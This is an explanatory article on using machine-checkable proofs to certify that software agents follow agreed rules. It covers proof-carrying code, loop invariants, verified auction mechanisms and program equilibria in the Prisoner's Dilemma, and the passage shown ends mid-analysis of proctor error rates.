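# Certifying by proof that agents follow agreed rules, and its limits for AI decision procedures

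## What would it mean to certify that an agent follows agreed rules?

Two parties can often both gain from an agreement that neither trusts the other to keep. The usual remedies are contracts, courts and reputation. Parties who act through software can also use certification by proof. Each party lets a program choose for it, and a machine produces a mathematical proof that the program follows rules the parties agreed on beforehand. Anyone who doubts the proof can check it. The idea draws on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science in which researchers prove statements about programs. An agent's decision procedure is the program or system that turns its information into choices. It may be ten lines of code or a large AI model, and the two differ greatly in how much anyone can prove about them.

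### An agreement that neither side can trust

The standard model of the difficulty is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D) without seeing the other's choice. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with Row's payoff first in each pair:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
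| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row gets one more by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Howard lists two further arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, and a defector is sure of at least 1, whereas a cooperator may get nothing. Repeating the game a fixed number of times does not change the outcome, since both players defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

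A promise does not change these payoffs. If Column believes Row's promise to cooperate, Row still gets 3 by breaking it. Each player therefore needs a reason beyond the other's word to expect cooperation. The philosopher David Gauthier held that rational agents would adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who are ready to do so, becoming "constrained maximizers" who escape such dilemmas. But *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) points out that Gauthier did not specify how an agent could adopt this disposition. An agent that did adopt it would still have to show others that it had.

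The prospects are better for programs, because a program's text determines what it will do with any given input. Howard replaced the players with programs, dropped the assumption of rationality, and let each program read the other's text, following a suggestion by the economist Ken Binmore. Whether a party will keep its agreement is then a question about its program's text.

### The proctor

In Howard's model each program has to make what it can of its opponent. A separate machine can do that work for both sides. "Proctor" is a convenient name for such a machine, after the person who supervises an examination. The arrangement has four steps:

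1. The parties fix the rules. A rule is a condition on a program's behaviour, which they state formally before anyone submits a program.
2. Each party submits a program that will choose for it.
3. For each program, the proctor either exhibits a proof that the program follows the rule or refuses the program.
4. Only programs whose proofs pass the check may act.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule might be "whatever the input, output C within 1,000 steps". The step limit excludes programs that run forever. Such a program never outputs D, so it would satisfy a rule that only forbade defection, leaving the other party waiting for a cooperative move that never came. Howard also required an answer within a fixed time or number of steps, because two programs that each try to simulate the other would otherwise compute indefinitely. If both programs are certified, each party gets 2, and neither can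 reach the payoff of 3 through its program. The parties must also agree on what happens after a refusal. If they then play the game unaided, each can expect 1.

A proctor delivers a proof that a suspicious party can check on its own machine, so the proctor's builders and their motives matter much less. A client who receives an auditor's opinion, by contrast, has to rely on the auditor's competence and honesty.

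A proof, in the narrow sense used here, is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by an inference rule. The axioms and inference rules are fixed, and together they make up a formal system. For example, a very small formal system for statements about even numbers has one axiom, "0 is even", and one inference rule, "from 'n is even', infer 'n + 2 is even'". In this system, the list "0 is even; 2 is even; 4 is even" is a proof of its last line. A certificate is a proof whose last line states that a particular program follows a particular rule. Certificates tend to be far longer than this example because the formal system has to describe the effect of every instruction in the programming language.

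The prover finds the proof, and can be a mathematician, a search program, or the party that wrote the submitted program. The checker is a small program that tests each step of the proof in order. For the even numbers, it only has to confirm that each line is the axiom or adds 2 to the number in an earlier line, so it rejects "0 is even; 3 is even" at the second line. Because a bad proof fails the check, people have to trust the checker but not the prover. Checking a proof also takes much less work than finding one. For example, finding out that 8,633 is 89 times 97 takes some searching, but confirming it takes one multiplication.

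Bai, Tadjouddine and Guo (2014), in *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions*, relied on this division of labour, which they took from proof-carrying code, a technique in which software comes with a proof about itself. The auctioneer proves a desirable property of the auction once. A buyer's software agent downloads the auction's specification and the claimed proof, runs a checker locally, and only then decides whether to join and how to bid. The proof in their scheme is about the auction house, whereas a proctor requires a proof about every participant's program.

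A proctor is sound if it never certifies a program that breaks the rule, and complete if it certifies every program that follows the rule. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a proctor that refuses every program is sound and one that certifies every program is complete. A more realistic proctor certifies a program for the cooperation rule only when the program's entire text is "output C". It is sound but not complete, because it would refuse a program that adds 2 and 2, outputs C if the sum is 4, and outputs D otherwise, even though that program never defects.

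The refused program follows the rule but is not certified, because it has no accepted proof. Refusal is therefore not evidence of cheating. For parties who distrust each other, soundness is the more urgent of the two properties. One false certificate can leave a party with 0 when it counted on 2, while an honest party whose program is needlessly refused can usually rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove things about.

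### Watching, testing and proving

Researchers on multi-agent systems (collections of programs that act for different owners) met the same problem in practice. *Specifying Open Agent Systems* (Artikis and Pitt, 2008) describes systems such as electronic markets and negotiation protocols, whose members come from different developers and have conflicting goals. These members may deliberately break the system's norms or simply fail to meet them. Game theory supplies mechanisms that withstand false bids and collusion. According to *Abstractions for Model-Checking Game-theoretic Properties of Auctions* (Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos, 2008), these work well in closed systems, where designers can program the agents with full knowledge of the mechanism. An agent that joins an open market has no such knowledge. In *Guaranteeing Properties for E-commerce Systems*, Guerin and Pitt (2002) expected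 owners to hesitate before delegating contracts or money to an agent without assurances, for example that no agent can profit from lying to its peers. They proposed specifying the rules publicly and proving the desired properties.

Guerin and Pitt (2003), in *Verification and Compliance Testing*, distinguish three kinds of information that may be available for checking whether agents follow the rules: the agents' internals, their observable behaviour, and the specification of the norms. Depending on which of these are available, an outsider can watch what an agent does, read or test its program, or prove a statement about all the program's possible runs.

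Watching how an agent behaves requires the least access to it. This may be the only option in open systems, where *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* rules out tests that depend on the agents' internal designs or on their beliefs, desires and intentions. Its main example is a fish market. The auctioneer announces a price, sells if exactly one bidder accepts, lowers the price if nobody does, and raises it if several do. An observer who sees all the messages can catch an auctioneer who lowers the price after two acceptances. But if no round drew two acceptances, the observer can't tell what the auctioneer would have done in that case.

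Monitoring also detects a violation only after it has happened, when the defector in a single Prisoner's Dilemma already has 3 and the victim 0. Detection deters only if a penalty follows. If a defection is detected with probability *q* and the defector is then fined *f*, in the same units as the payoffs, defecting is worth 3 − *qf* on average against a cooperator and 1 − *qf* against a defector, while cooperating is still worth 2 and 0. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases when *qf* is greater than 1. If only one defection in four is detected, the fine has to exceed 4, which is more than any player can win in the game, and somebody must have the power to collect it. Parties under a common court may manage this, but those without one need assurance before they act, which a certificate provides.

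An intermediate option is to check agents' interactions while the system runs. In *Assuring Agent Interaction through Run-time Monitoring and Control*, Aldahash (2023) notes that researchers have mostly verified these interactions at design time, and argues for run-time checks because agents differ and their environment changes. A monitor between an agent and the others can block a forbidden message before it arrives, but it cannot make the agent send a required one.

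An examiner who has the program can read it or test it, but readers overlook things, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A program that takes a 64-bit number as input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Almost any realistic round of testing would miss a line that makes the program defect on one chosen input.

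Smaller systems can be verified by model checking, in which a machine inspects every state the system can be in, so the result has the force of a proof. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports applying this method to the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. After two simplifications, it took a quarter of a second to verify, for any number of bidders, that the auction is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by bidding something other than their true valuation. The paper adds that the program is worth checking even when the theory of the auction is well understood, because people can introduce errors when they turn the design into a working auction.

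### Wording a rule so that a proof can reach it

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) asked whether a given program, whenever it uses a communication language, respects the language's formal definition of what each message means. For example, the definition might allow an agent to send "inform *φ*" only if the agent believes *φ*. Checking compliance is then ordinary program verification, which means showing that the condition holds every time the program sends the message.

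It is hard to certify that an agent follows a rule that depends on what the agent "believes". FIPA, one of the standards for agent communication at the time, defined its messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, and Wooldridge objected that nobody understood how to attribute such states to a program. There was therefore no basis for a proof about the program's beliefs. In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) still held that one cannot in general determine whether an agent complies with such rules.

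Wooldridge replaced belief with a technical notion of knowledge. A program's local state consists of its current position in its code and the values of its variables. The program knows *φ* in a given local state if *φ* is true whenever the program is in that state. For example, a program whose variable *x* holds 7 knows that *x* is greater than 6, because *x* is greater than 6 whenever the program is in that state. Knowledge in this sense does not imply an inner life. The definition turns the rule about honest messages into a statement about a program's states, which a proof can address.

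Wooldridge's example is an eight-line program that begins by setting *x* to 5. It promises to refrain from announcing "*x* > 6" until *x* equals 7. Then it repeatedly adds 1 to *x* until *x* exceeds 6, and announces "*x* > 6". The language's rules allow an agent to announce only what it knows, and to promise to refrain only if it knows that it will. The program leaves its loop only when *x* exceeds 6, so the announcement is true, and the program knows it because *x* is one of its own variables. Since *x* increases from 5 in steps of 1, it equals 7 when the loop ends, so the program keeps its promise. Another line announces that *x* is not 5, which would be false at that point, but the line never runs because a jump just before it skips it whenever *x* is 5, and *x* is always 5 there.

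Wooldridge claims on this basis that the program respects the language, though he only sketches the formal proof. He reasons from the program's text, without trial runs. His argument holds whatever the other agents do, because no agent in his model can alter another's memory.

Parties who want certificates therefore have to word their rules carefully. Compliance with "bargain in good faith" can't be proved until someone restates the rule as a condition on states and actions, and the restatement may lose part of what the parties meant. They also have to give up some privacy, at least towards the proctor, because a proof about every run needs the program's internals, which participants in open systems normally keep to themselves. Even full access does not guarantee a verdict. In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) showed that the verification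 problem is undecidable for systems that agents may join and leave at run time, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. They also identified a class of such systems for which an algorithm does.

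## How is a proof of compliance made and checked?

Proof-carrying code lets a computer run programs from strangers, because each program arrives with a proof that it obeys the computer's rules. *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions* borrowed it for auctions. Necula and Lee (1996) developed the technique in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* for the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs run fast inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one can overwrite other programs' data. The usual defence is to check each memory access as it happens, which slows the program down.

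### Proof-carrying code

The technique involves a host, which will run the program, and a supplier, which wrote it.

1. The host publishes a safety policy. The policy has a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when the program starts, and a list of the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use. It also includes a verification-condition generator, a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
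2. The supplier runs the generator on its program to obtain the statement.
3. The supplier proves the statement by any method it likes and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The host runs the generator on the program it has received, and checks that the attached proof really proves the resulting statement.
5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the program with no further checks.

In proctor terms, the policy is the rule, the attached proof is the certificate, and the host is its own proctor.

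The generator starts at the program's last instruction and works backward. At each instruction it records what must be true beforehand for the rest of the program to be safe. Suppose a program adds 8 to *x* and then writes to memory address *x*. The write is safe if address *x* is writable. Before the addition, the condition becomes "address *x* + 8 is writable". A branch produces two conditions, one for each path the program might take. When the generator reaches the first instruction, it has a condition on the program's starting state, and the supplier must prove that every state satisfying the precondition also satisfies this condition.

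In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word if the tag is not 0. For speed, it loads the data word and computes the sum before it tests the tag. This order satisfies the generator's conditions, which concern only reads and writes, because the program writes nothing until it has tested the tag. The host's checker took 1.4 milliseconds to accept the proof.

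The host itself computes the statement that the proof must establish, so altering the program after the supplier has proved it safe cannot get an unsafe program accepted. A change usually alters the statement, and the old proof then fails. If the altered program still passes, it obeys the policy. A digital signature gives weaker assurance because it only identifies the program's source, and a supplier can sign an unsafe program.

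### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also protected certain processor registers and required all jumps to go forward, which guarantees that the filter stops. They wrote four filters by hand for a 175-megahertz DEC Alpha computer.

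| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times longer than it took to check one. When the prover could not finish a proof, they had to add a fact of arithmetic to it, which it kept for later proofs.

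Once accepted, the certified filters ran about 10 times faster than the BSD Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. They also ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. For the TCP filter, the faster running made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD method, and after 28,000 when compared with fault isolation. On a network carrying about 1,000 packets a second, that is roughly one second and half a minute.

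The experiment was an easy case because its rule concerned only safety and its filters contained no loops. A filter that selected the wrong packets would still have passed. In NASA's *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Proof-Carrying Code and Software Certification* (2009), Andrew Appel recalls that proving a program correct, as opposed to safe, was impractical in the late 1990s, and argues that it had since become practical for some properties. Necula and Lee also certified one program with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum routine. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's own version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write part of the proof by hand because their prover could not find the loop's invariant.

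### A program that shares out 100 units

A loop may run any number of times, so the generator cannot write out every pass. The supplier instead provides a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the program reaches the loop and remains true after each pass. The following program, which shares out a stock of 100 units, needs one:

```
total = 0
for each request r:
    grant = min(r, 100 - total)
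    total = total + grant
```

If the requests are 60, 30 and 25, the program grants 60, 30 and 10, and anyone who asks later gets nothing. The rule is that total never exceeds 100. The precondition is that every request satisfies *r* ≥ 0, and the invariant is 0 ≤ total ≤ 100. With the invariant in place, the supplier has three verification conditions to prove:

1. **Start:** 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 100, because total begins at 0.
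2. **Step:** if 0 ≤ total ≤ 100 and *r* ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ total + min(*r*, 100 − total) ≤ 100.
3. **Rule:** if 0 ≤ total ≤ 100, then total ≤ 100.

Conditions 1 and 3 follow immediately. Condition 2 has two cases. If *r* is at most 100 − total, the program grants *r*. The new total is total + *r*, which is at least 0 because neither number is negative, and at most total + (100 − total) = 100. If *r* is greater than 100 − total, the program grants 100 − total, and the new total is exactly 100. In both cases the invariant still holds after the pass. It therefore holds after one request, then after two, and so on for any number.

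The proof uses *r* ≥ 0 in the first case, to show that total does not fall below 0. Without this condition, somebody could request −50 units when total is 20. The program would grant the request, and total would drop to −30. That is still below 100, so the program would not have broken the rule as stated, but the next person could then request and get 130 units from a stock of 100. With *r* ≥ 0, no grant is negative, so total is the amount handed out and the rule does what the parties presumably wanted. If the host does not guarantee *r* ≥ 0, the supplier can add a line that treats negative requests as 0. Necula and Lee recommend such extra run-time checks where a proof is otherwise hard to find, although they slow the program somewhat.

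The argument above uses ordinary whole numbers, but a processor's numbers wrap around when they get too large, so Necula and Lee's inference rules describe the processor's arithmetic. The program still complies under these rules, because it only adds a grant of at most 100 to a total of at most 100. But a programmer might replace the second-last line with "if total + *r* is at most 100, grant *r*; otherwise grant 100 − total". The two versions are equivalent in whole-number arithmetic, but on a processor an enormous *r* can make total + *r* wrap around to a negative number. That number is less than 100, so the program grants the enormous request in full.

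A variant of the program might grant *r* in full whenever total is below 100, and nothing once total reaches 100. The step condition would then require that if 0 ≤ total < 100 and *r* ≥ 0, then total + *r* ≤ 100. This is false when total is 99 and *r* is 5, because the new total is 104. A sound proctor can't accept a proof of a false statement, so this certificate fails. No other invariant would work either, because the program does break the rule when it receives a request for 99 and then one for 5.

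A step condition can fail even when the program follows the rule. Take a program that ignores the size of the requests and grants 10 units each time while total is below 100. Its total goes 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, so it follows the rule. But the step condition fails with the same invariant, because the invariant allows a total of 95, which would become 105. The program never reaches 95, and to exclude such totals the supplier has to add "total is a multiple of 10" to the invariant. A total below 100 is then at most 90, so adding 10 cannot take it past 100, and the step condition holds. Finding the right invariant requires some understanding of why the program works, and Necula and Lee considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

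### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, because the prover has to choose each step and the checker only has to confirm it. If ten inference rules are available at every step, there are 10<sup>17</sup> ways to choose 17 steps in a row, and most of them don't produce a proof. A checker who is given the right steps has only those 17 to check. The Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, was open for 60 years. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) recounts that a computer then found a 17-step proof after searching for eight days, and that people could check it by hand.

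A proof is easy to check only if it spells out every step. The same paper describes a long proof by the mathematician Thomas Hales, which twelve referees studied for five years. They could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct, and Hales set out to put it into a form a machine could check.

Proof-carrying code has the supplier find the proof, which is harder than checking it. The supplier knows why its program should work, can rewrite the program if the proof is difficult, and has a reason to do the search because it wants the program accepted. A host that searched for proofs itself would have to do so for every program it received, and a hostile supplier could keep it busy with programs it could not prove compliant. Whether an arbitrary program complies is also undecidable in general. When the supplier provides the proof, the host's work depends mostly on the size of the certificate.

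According to Necula and Lee, a proof can in principle be exponentially larger than its program. A run of 30 two-way branches has over a billion paths through it, and a proof that treated each path separately would be too large to use. Placing invariants between the branches helps, because it splits the program into short pieces with separate proofs. Compilers can also produce compact certificates for some properties. In the NASA proceedings, Juan Chen describes a 200,000-line compiler that attaches type information to the compiled program, which a checker can use to confirm that the program is safe. The type information added about 36% to the size of code and data, and checking it took about 2% of the compilation time.

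Linux developers have met the same trade-off with eBPF, a modern relative of the packet filter. Linux lets users load small eBPF programs into its kernel, which first runs its own safety analysis on them and rejects some that are safe. At the Linux Plumbers Conference (2021), researchers proposed that applications supply complete safety proofs, which the kernel would only have to check. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that the proofs were very large and that the project disbanded. In *bpf*, Sun (2025) proposed a more modest scheme for Linux, in which the kernel requests a proof only when its own analysis is not precise enough.

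An example from Cai and colleagues closely resembles the 100-unit program. An eBPF program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *u* bytes, and the program limits the second to the remaining 800 − *u*. The kernel's analysis tracks the range of each number separately. It calculates that the second record starts between 0 and 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long, so the record might end at byte 1,600, and the kernel rejects the program. For the 100-unit program, the same method would give a total of up to 100, a grant of up to 100, and a possible new total of 200. In both cases, the analysis does not track that the second number is limited to what the first leaves over.

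The certificate restores this connection. The kernel generates the condition under which the program would be unsafe, namely that *u* is between 0 and 800 and the second record ends beyond byte 800. A solver that runs outside the kernel and need not be trusted then proves that this is impossible. Its certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and the central equation in the proof is *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the existing Linux checker and built a replacement. In their tests, 98.6% of certificates took 12 to 13 millionths of a second to check.

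### Proving that honesty pays

The rules so far concern memory and quantities. Parties who submit to a common decision mechanism, such as an auction or a system for assigning school places, may also want assurance that they can't do better by lying to it. In *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015) point out that this property does little good if people don't believe the mechanism has it. Officials in Denver and New Orleans told parents that their best strategy was to list schools in their true order of preference, which was correct, but few parents trusted the advice. In an Israeli system for admitting psychology graduates, nearly 20% of applicants plainly misreported their preferences although honesty was optimal. Barthe and colleagues propose, as *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions* did, that the designer supply a proof,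 which participants can check without understanding it.

Unlike "total never exceeds 100", "honesty pays" compares two runs of the same program. The participant reports the truth in the first run and something else in the second, and the payoff in the first must be at least as high. In a Vickrey auction, for example, suppose the item is worth *v* to a bidder and the highest rival bid is *h*, which is the price the bidder pays after winning. Whatever the bid, the payoff is *v* − *h* after winning and 0 after losing. An honest bid of *v* wins when *v* is greater than *h* and loses when it is smaller, so it always secures the better of the two payoffs.

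The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to choices among many possible outcomes. It selects the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others. Barthe and colleagues wrote the mechanism and a participant's payoff as a program, and annotated it with properties that should hold at various points. Their tool then automatically verified that honest reporting is optimal, which nobody had formally verified for VCG before.

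Their main case was harder. In 2011, Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian published a method that takes any algorithm for choosing an outcome from people's reports and turns it into a mechanism in which honesty is optimal on average. Let *t* be a participant's true type, meaning the private information that determines what each outcome is worth to them, and let *t*′ be any false report. The property is

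E[value(*t*, outcome if I report *t*) − payment] ≥ E[value(*t*, outcome if I report *t*′) − payment],

where E is the average over the other participants' types, which come from a known distribution, and over the mechanism's own random choices. The others report honestly. Economists call this Bayesian incentive compatibility.

The method replaces each participant's report with a substitute before running the algorithm. To choose the substitute, it draws some fictitious participants from the known distribution and places the real one at random among them. It then draws one substitute type for each member of this group from the same distribution, and uses VCG to match participants with substitutes. The algorithm receives the substitute matched to the real participant. The proof that honesty is a participant's best strategy has two parts. First, if a participant's true type comes from the known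 distribution and they report it, their substitute also follows that distribution, because the real participant is a random member of the group and every substitute is matched to someone. So to any one participant, the algorithm's other inputs look like honest reports. Second, VCG is therefore matching on each substitute's true average value to the participant, and under VCG a participant gains nothing by lying.

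To verify this by machine, Barthe and colleagues again wrote the payoff as a program and annotated it. Automatic solvers then proved all but three of the resulting conditions, and ran out of time on those. The researchers proved two of the three, both fairly routine, by hand in Coq, a general-purpose proof assistant. The third stated that substitutes follow the known distribution. To prove it, they used another proof assistant to transform the program in stages, each equivalent to the last, until only a single random draw from the distribution remained. These three proofs took more time than any other part of the work. The researchers also started from a proof by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian, so the machine only had to confirm an existing argument. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* notes that even the quick model check of the Vickrey auction depended on a person first proving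 that the simplifications behind it were sound.

The proof covers the general method, so it applies to every algorithm plugged into it, with any number of participants. It also depends on the method's assumptions. If participants' types do not come from the distribution that the mechanism uses, the certificate no longer shows that honesty is their best policy. Barthe and colleagues concluded that tools for verifying one-shot mechanisms were ready for use, but that it was less clear which mechanisms the tools could handle. In their experience, the difficulty depends more on how complicated the proof is than on how complicated the mechanism is.

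## What does a certificate change in a game?

In a Vickrey auction, a bidder only needs the certificate to see that honesty is the best strategy, which it already is. A certificate can't work this way in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation is not a player's best strategy there. It helps only if the other player's program can respond to it, and game theorists study such responses in program games.

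### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and chooses a move. The players then get the original game's payoffs for those moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to switch programs. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* with the example of two programmers who share a computer and each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each does best by using the other's space and keeping their own closed, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

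Tennenholtz's solution relies on an idea he traces to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. Both players submit this program: "if the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". The texts match, so both programs cooperate, and with Howard's payoffs each player gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, the texts differ, Column's program defects, and Row gets at most 1. The usual argument for defecting compares Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed. It fails here because changing Row's program changes Column's move.

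R. P. McAfee, in an unpublished paper of 1984, and Howard, in 1988, had independently found the same solution earlier. Howard also showed how a program can recognise its own text. His program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. This avoids including a full copy of the program, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. The instructions check whether the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage, first without quotation marks and then with them, so only an exact copy passes.

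Howard called this strategy MIRROR and imagined a tournament between five copies of it and five programs that always defect. Every program plays each of the other nine once. A MIRROR program scores 2 points against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. A defector scores 1 point in every game, for a total of 9.

MIRROR does not cooperate with a program whose code differs from its own by even one space. Adding a space to both the instructions and the quoted copy produces another program that cooperates with exact copies of itself but defects against the original. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) expected a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to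 anticipate each of them. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutines that handle the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the programs could differ elsewhere, but those subroutines would still have to match exactly.

Looser tests are easier to fool. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program whose text contained a particular string, understood to mean "I will cooperate with you". A defector can include the string too. Howard mentions the same problem in biology, where it is known as the green-beard effect. A gene might give its carriers a visible label and make them help others who have it, but a mutant that had the label but didn't help would exploit them.

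It is hard to work out what an opponent's code does. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), such analysis was so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. LaVictoire and colleagues instead propose programs that search for proofs about each other. A certificate from a proctor is a simpler remedy. It labels a program regardless of how the code is worded, and no defector can get one if the proctor is sound.

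### How much programs can enforce

Tennenholtz also proved a general result about which payoffs program equilibria can produce. It is a folk theorem, a name economists use for results of this kind about repeated games, but it applies to a game played once. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, even when the player makes the best possible reply:

*v<sub>i</sub>* = min over the others' strategies of (max over player *i*'s strategies of player *i*'s payoff).

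In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best reply then earns 1. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly random, produces it. It is individually rational if every player gets at least their threat point. By Tennenholtz's theorem, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational.

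Players can reach a given set of payoffs by all submitting the same program text, which lists each player's part in the chosen outcome and a punishment to use against each player. If all the texts match, everyone plays their part. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to the threat point, so nobody gains by switching alone.

With Howard's payoffs, a player's own cooperation costs that player 1, and the other's cooperation is worth 2. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, their average payoffs are therefore

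Row: 1 + 2*q* − *p*  Column: 1 + 2*p* − *q*.

Any *p* and *q* that give both players at least 1 can be part of a program equilibrium. This includes mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1. It also includes an arrangement in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60% of the time, which gives Row 1.2 and Column 2.4. Once programs can read each other, the players can enforce a wide range of agreements, fair and unfair, but they still have to agree on one.

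### One bit from the proctor

The proctor can give each program a single bit instead of the other program's full text. The bit is 1 if the proctor has certified the other program and 0 if it has not. The rule is "cooperate when the bit is 1". Unlike the proctor described earlier, this one lets programs play even if it refuses to certify them.

The proctor can check each program separately, even though their cooperation may seem circular, because the rule only concerns how a program responds to an input. The proctor can prove from the text of Row's program that it outputs C on input 1, without knowing what Column has submitted. It then does the same for Column, and sends out the bits only after it has decided both cases. The proctor could not check the rule "cooperate with any program that cooperates with you" one program at a time, because Row's move would depend on Column's, which would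 depend on Row's.

A program that doesn't randomize can behave in only four ways, because it picks one of two moves for each value of the bit. Suppose Column submits a conditional program, which cooperates on 1 and defects on 0. The proctor certifies it, so Row's program receives a 1.

| Row's output on 0 | Row's output on 1 | Does the proctor certify it? | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | C | Yes | 2 |
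| C | C | Yes | 2 |
| D | D | No | 1 |
| C | D | No | 1 |

Row can't get more than 2, so two conditional programs are in equilibrium at 2 each, even if they share no code. If five differently written conditional programs replaced the MIRROR copies in Howard's tournament, the scores would still be 13 and 9.

A program's output when the bit is 0 also matters, although the rule does not mention it. Two programs that always cooperate would both get certificates, but they are not in equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by switching to a program that always defects. The parties can add "defect when the bit is 0" to the rule, or leave each player to take this precaution.

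Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If Column's program always defects, Row's best reply is still to defect, whatever the bits are. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for program games where programs receive any amount of information about each other, from nothing to the full text. If the players do not randomise in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, that equilibrium survives, because they can submit programs that ignore their input, and then neither gains by switching.

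The proctor therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. It also makes cooperation safe to try, because a conditional program that meets a defector gets 1, the same as an always-defecting program would. Suppose getting a certificate lowers Row's payoff by *c*, and Row thinks Column will submit a conditional program with probability *p* and an always-defecting one otherwise. A conditional program then earns Row 1 + *p* − *c* on average, and an always-defecting one earns 1, so Row gains from certification if *p* is greater than *c*.

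A second theorem by Duclaux and colleagues covers games in which each player can always swap their program for one that makes any move they like, without the opponent's program being able to detect the change. Without randomisation, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, so information about programs adds no new ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. A sound proctor prevents such swaps, because no certified program defects when it receives a 1. Testing prevents them less reliably, because it covers only some inputs. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if programs cannot distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

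### When the proctor makes mistakes

A real proctor may refuse a compliant program because nobody found a proof in time, or a bug in its checker may lead it to certify a program that breaks the rule. Let δ be the probability that it refuses a compliant program and ε the probability that it certifies an always-defecting one, with errors on the two programs independent.

If both players submit conditional programs, there are four cases:

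| Which programs get certificates? | Probability | Row's move | Column's move | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − δ)² | C | C | 2 |
| Row's only | δ(1 − δ) | D | C | 3 |
| Column's only | δ(1 − δ) | C | D | 0 |
| Neither | δ² | D | D | 1 |

When only Row's program has a certificate, it receives a 0 and defects, while Column's receives a 1 and cooperates. Row's average payoff is

2(1 − δ)² + 3δ(1 − δ) + 0 + δ² = 2 − δ.

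Now suppose Row submits an always-defecting program instead. With probability ε, the proctor certifies it, Column's program cooperates, and Row gets 3. Otherwise Column's program defects and Row gets 1. It makes no difference whether Column's program has a certificate, because Row's program ignores its bit. Row's average payoff is

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Compliance is at least as good as defection when 2 − δ ≥ 1 + 2ε, that is, when

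δ + 2ε ≤ 1.

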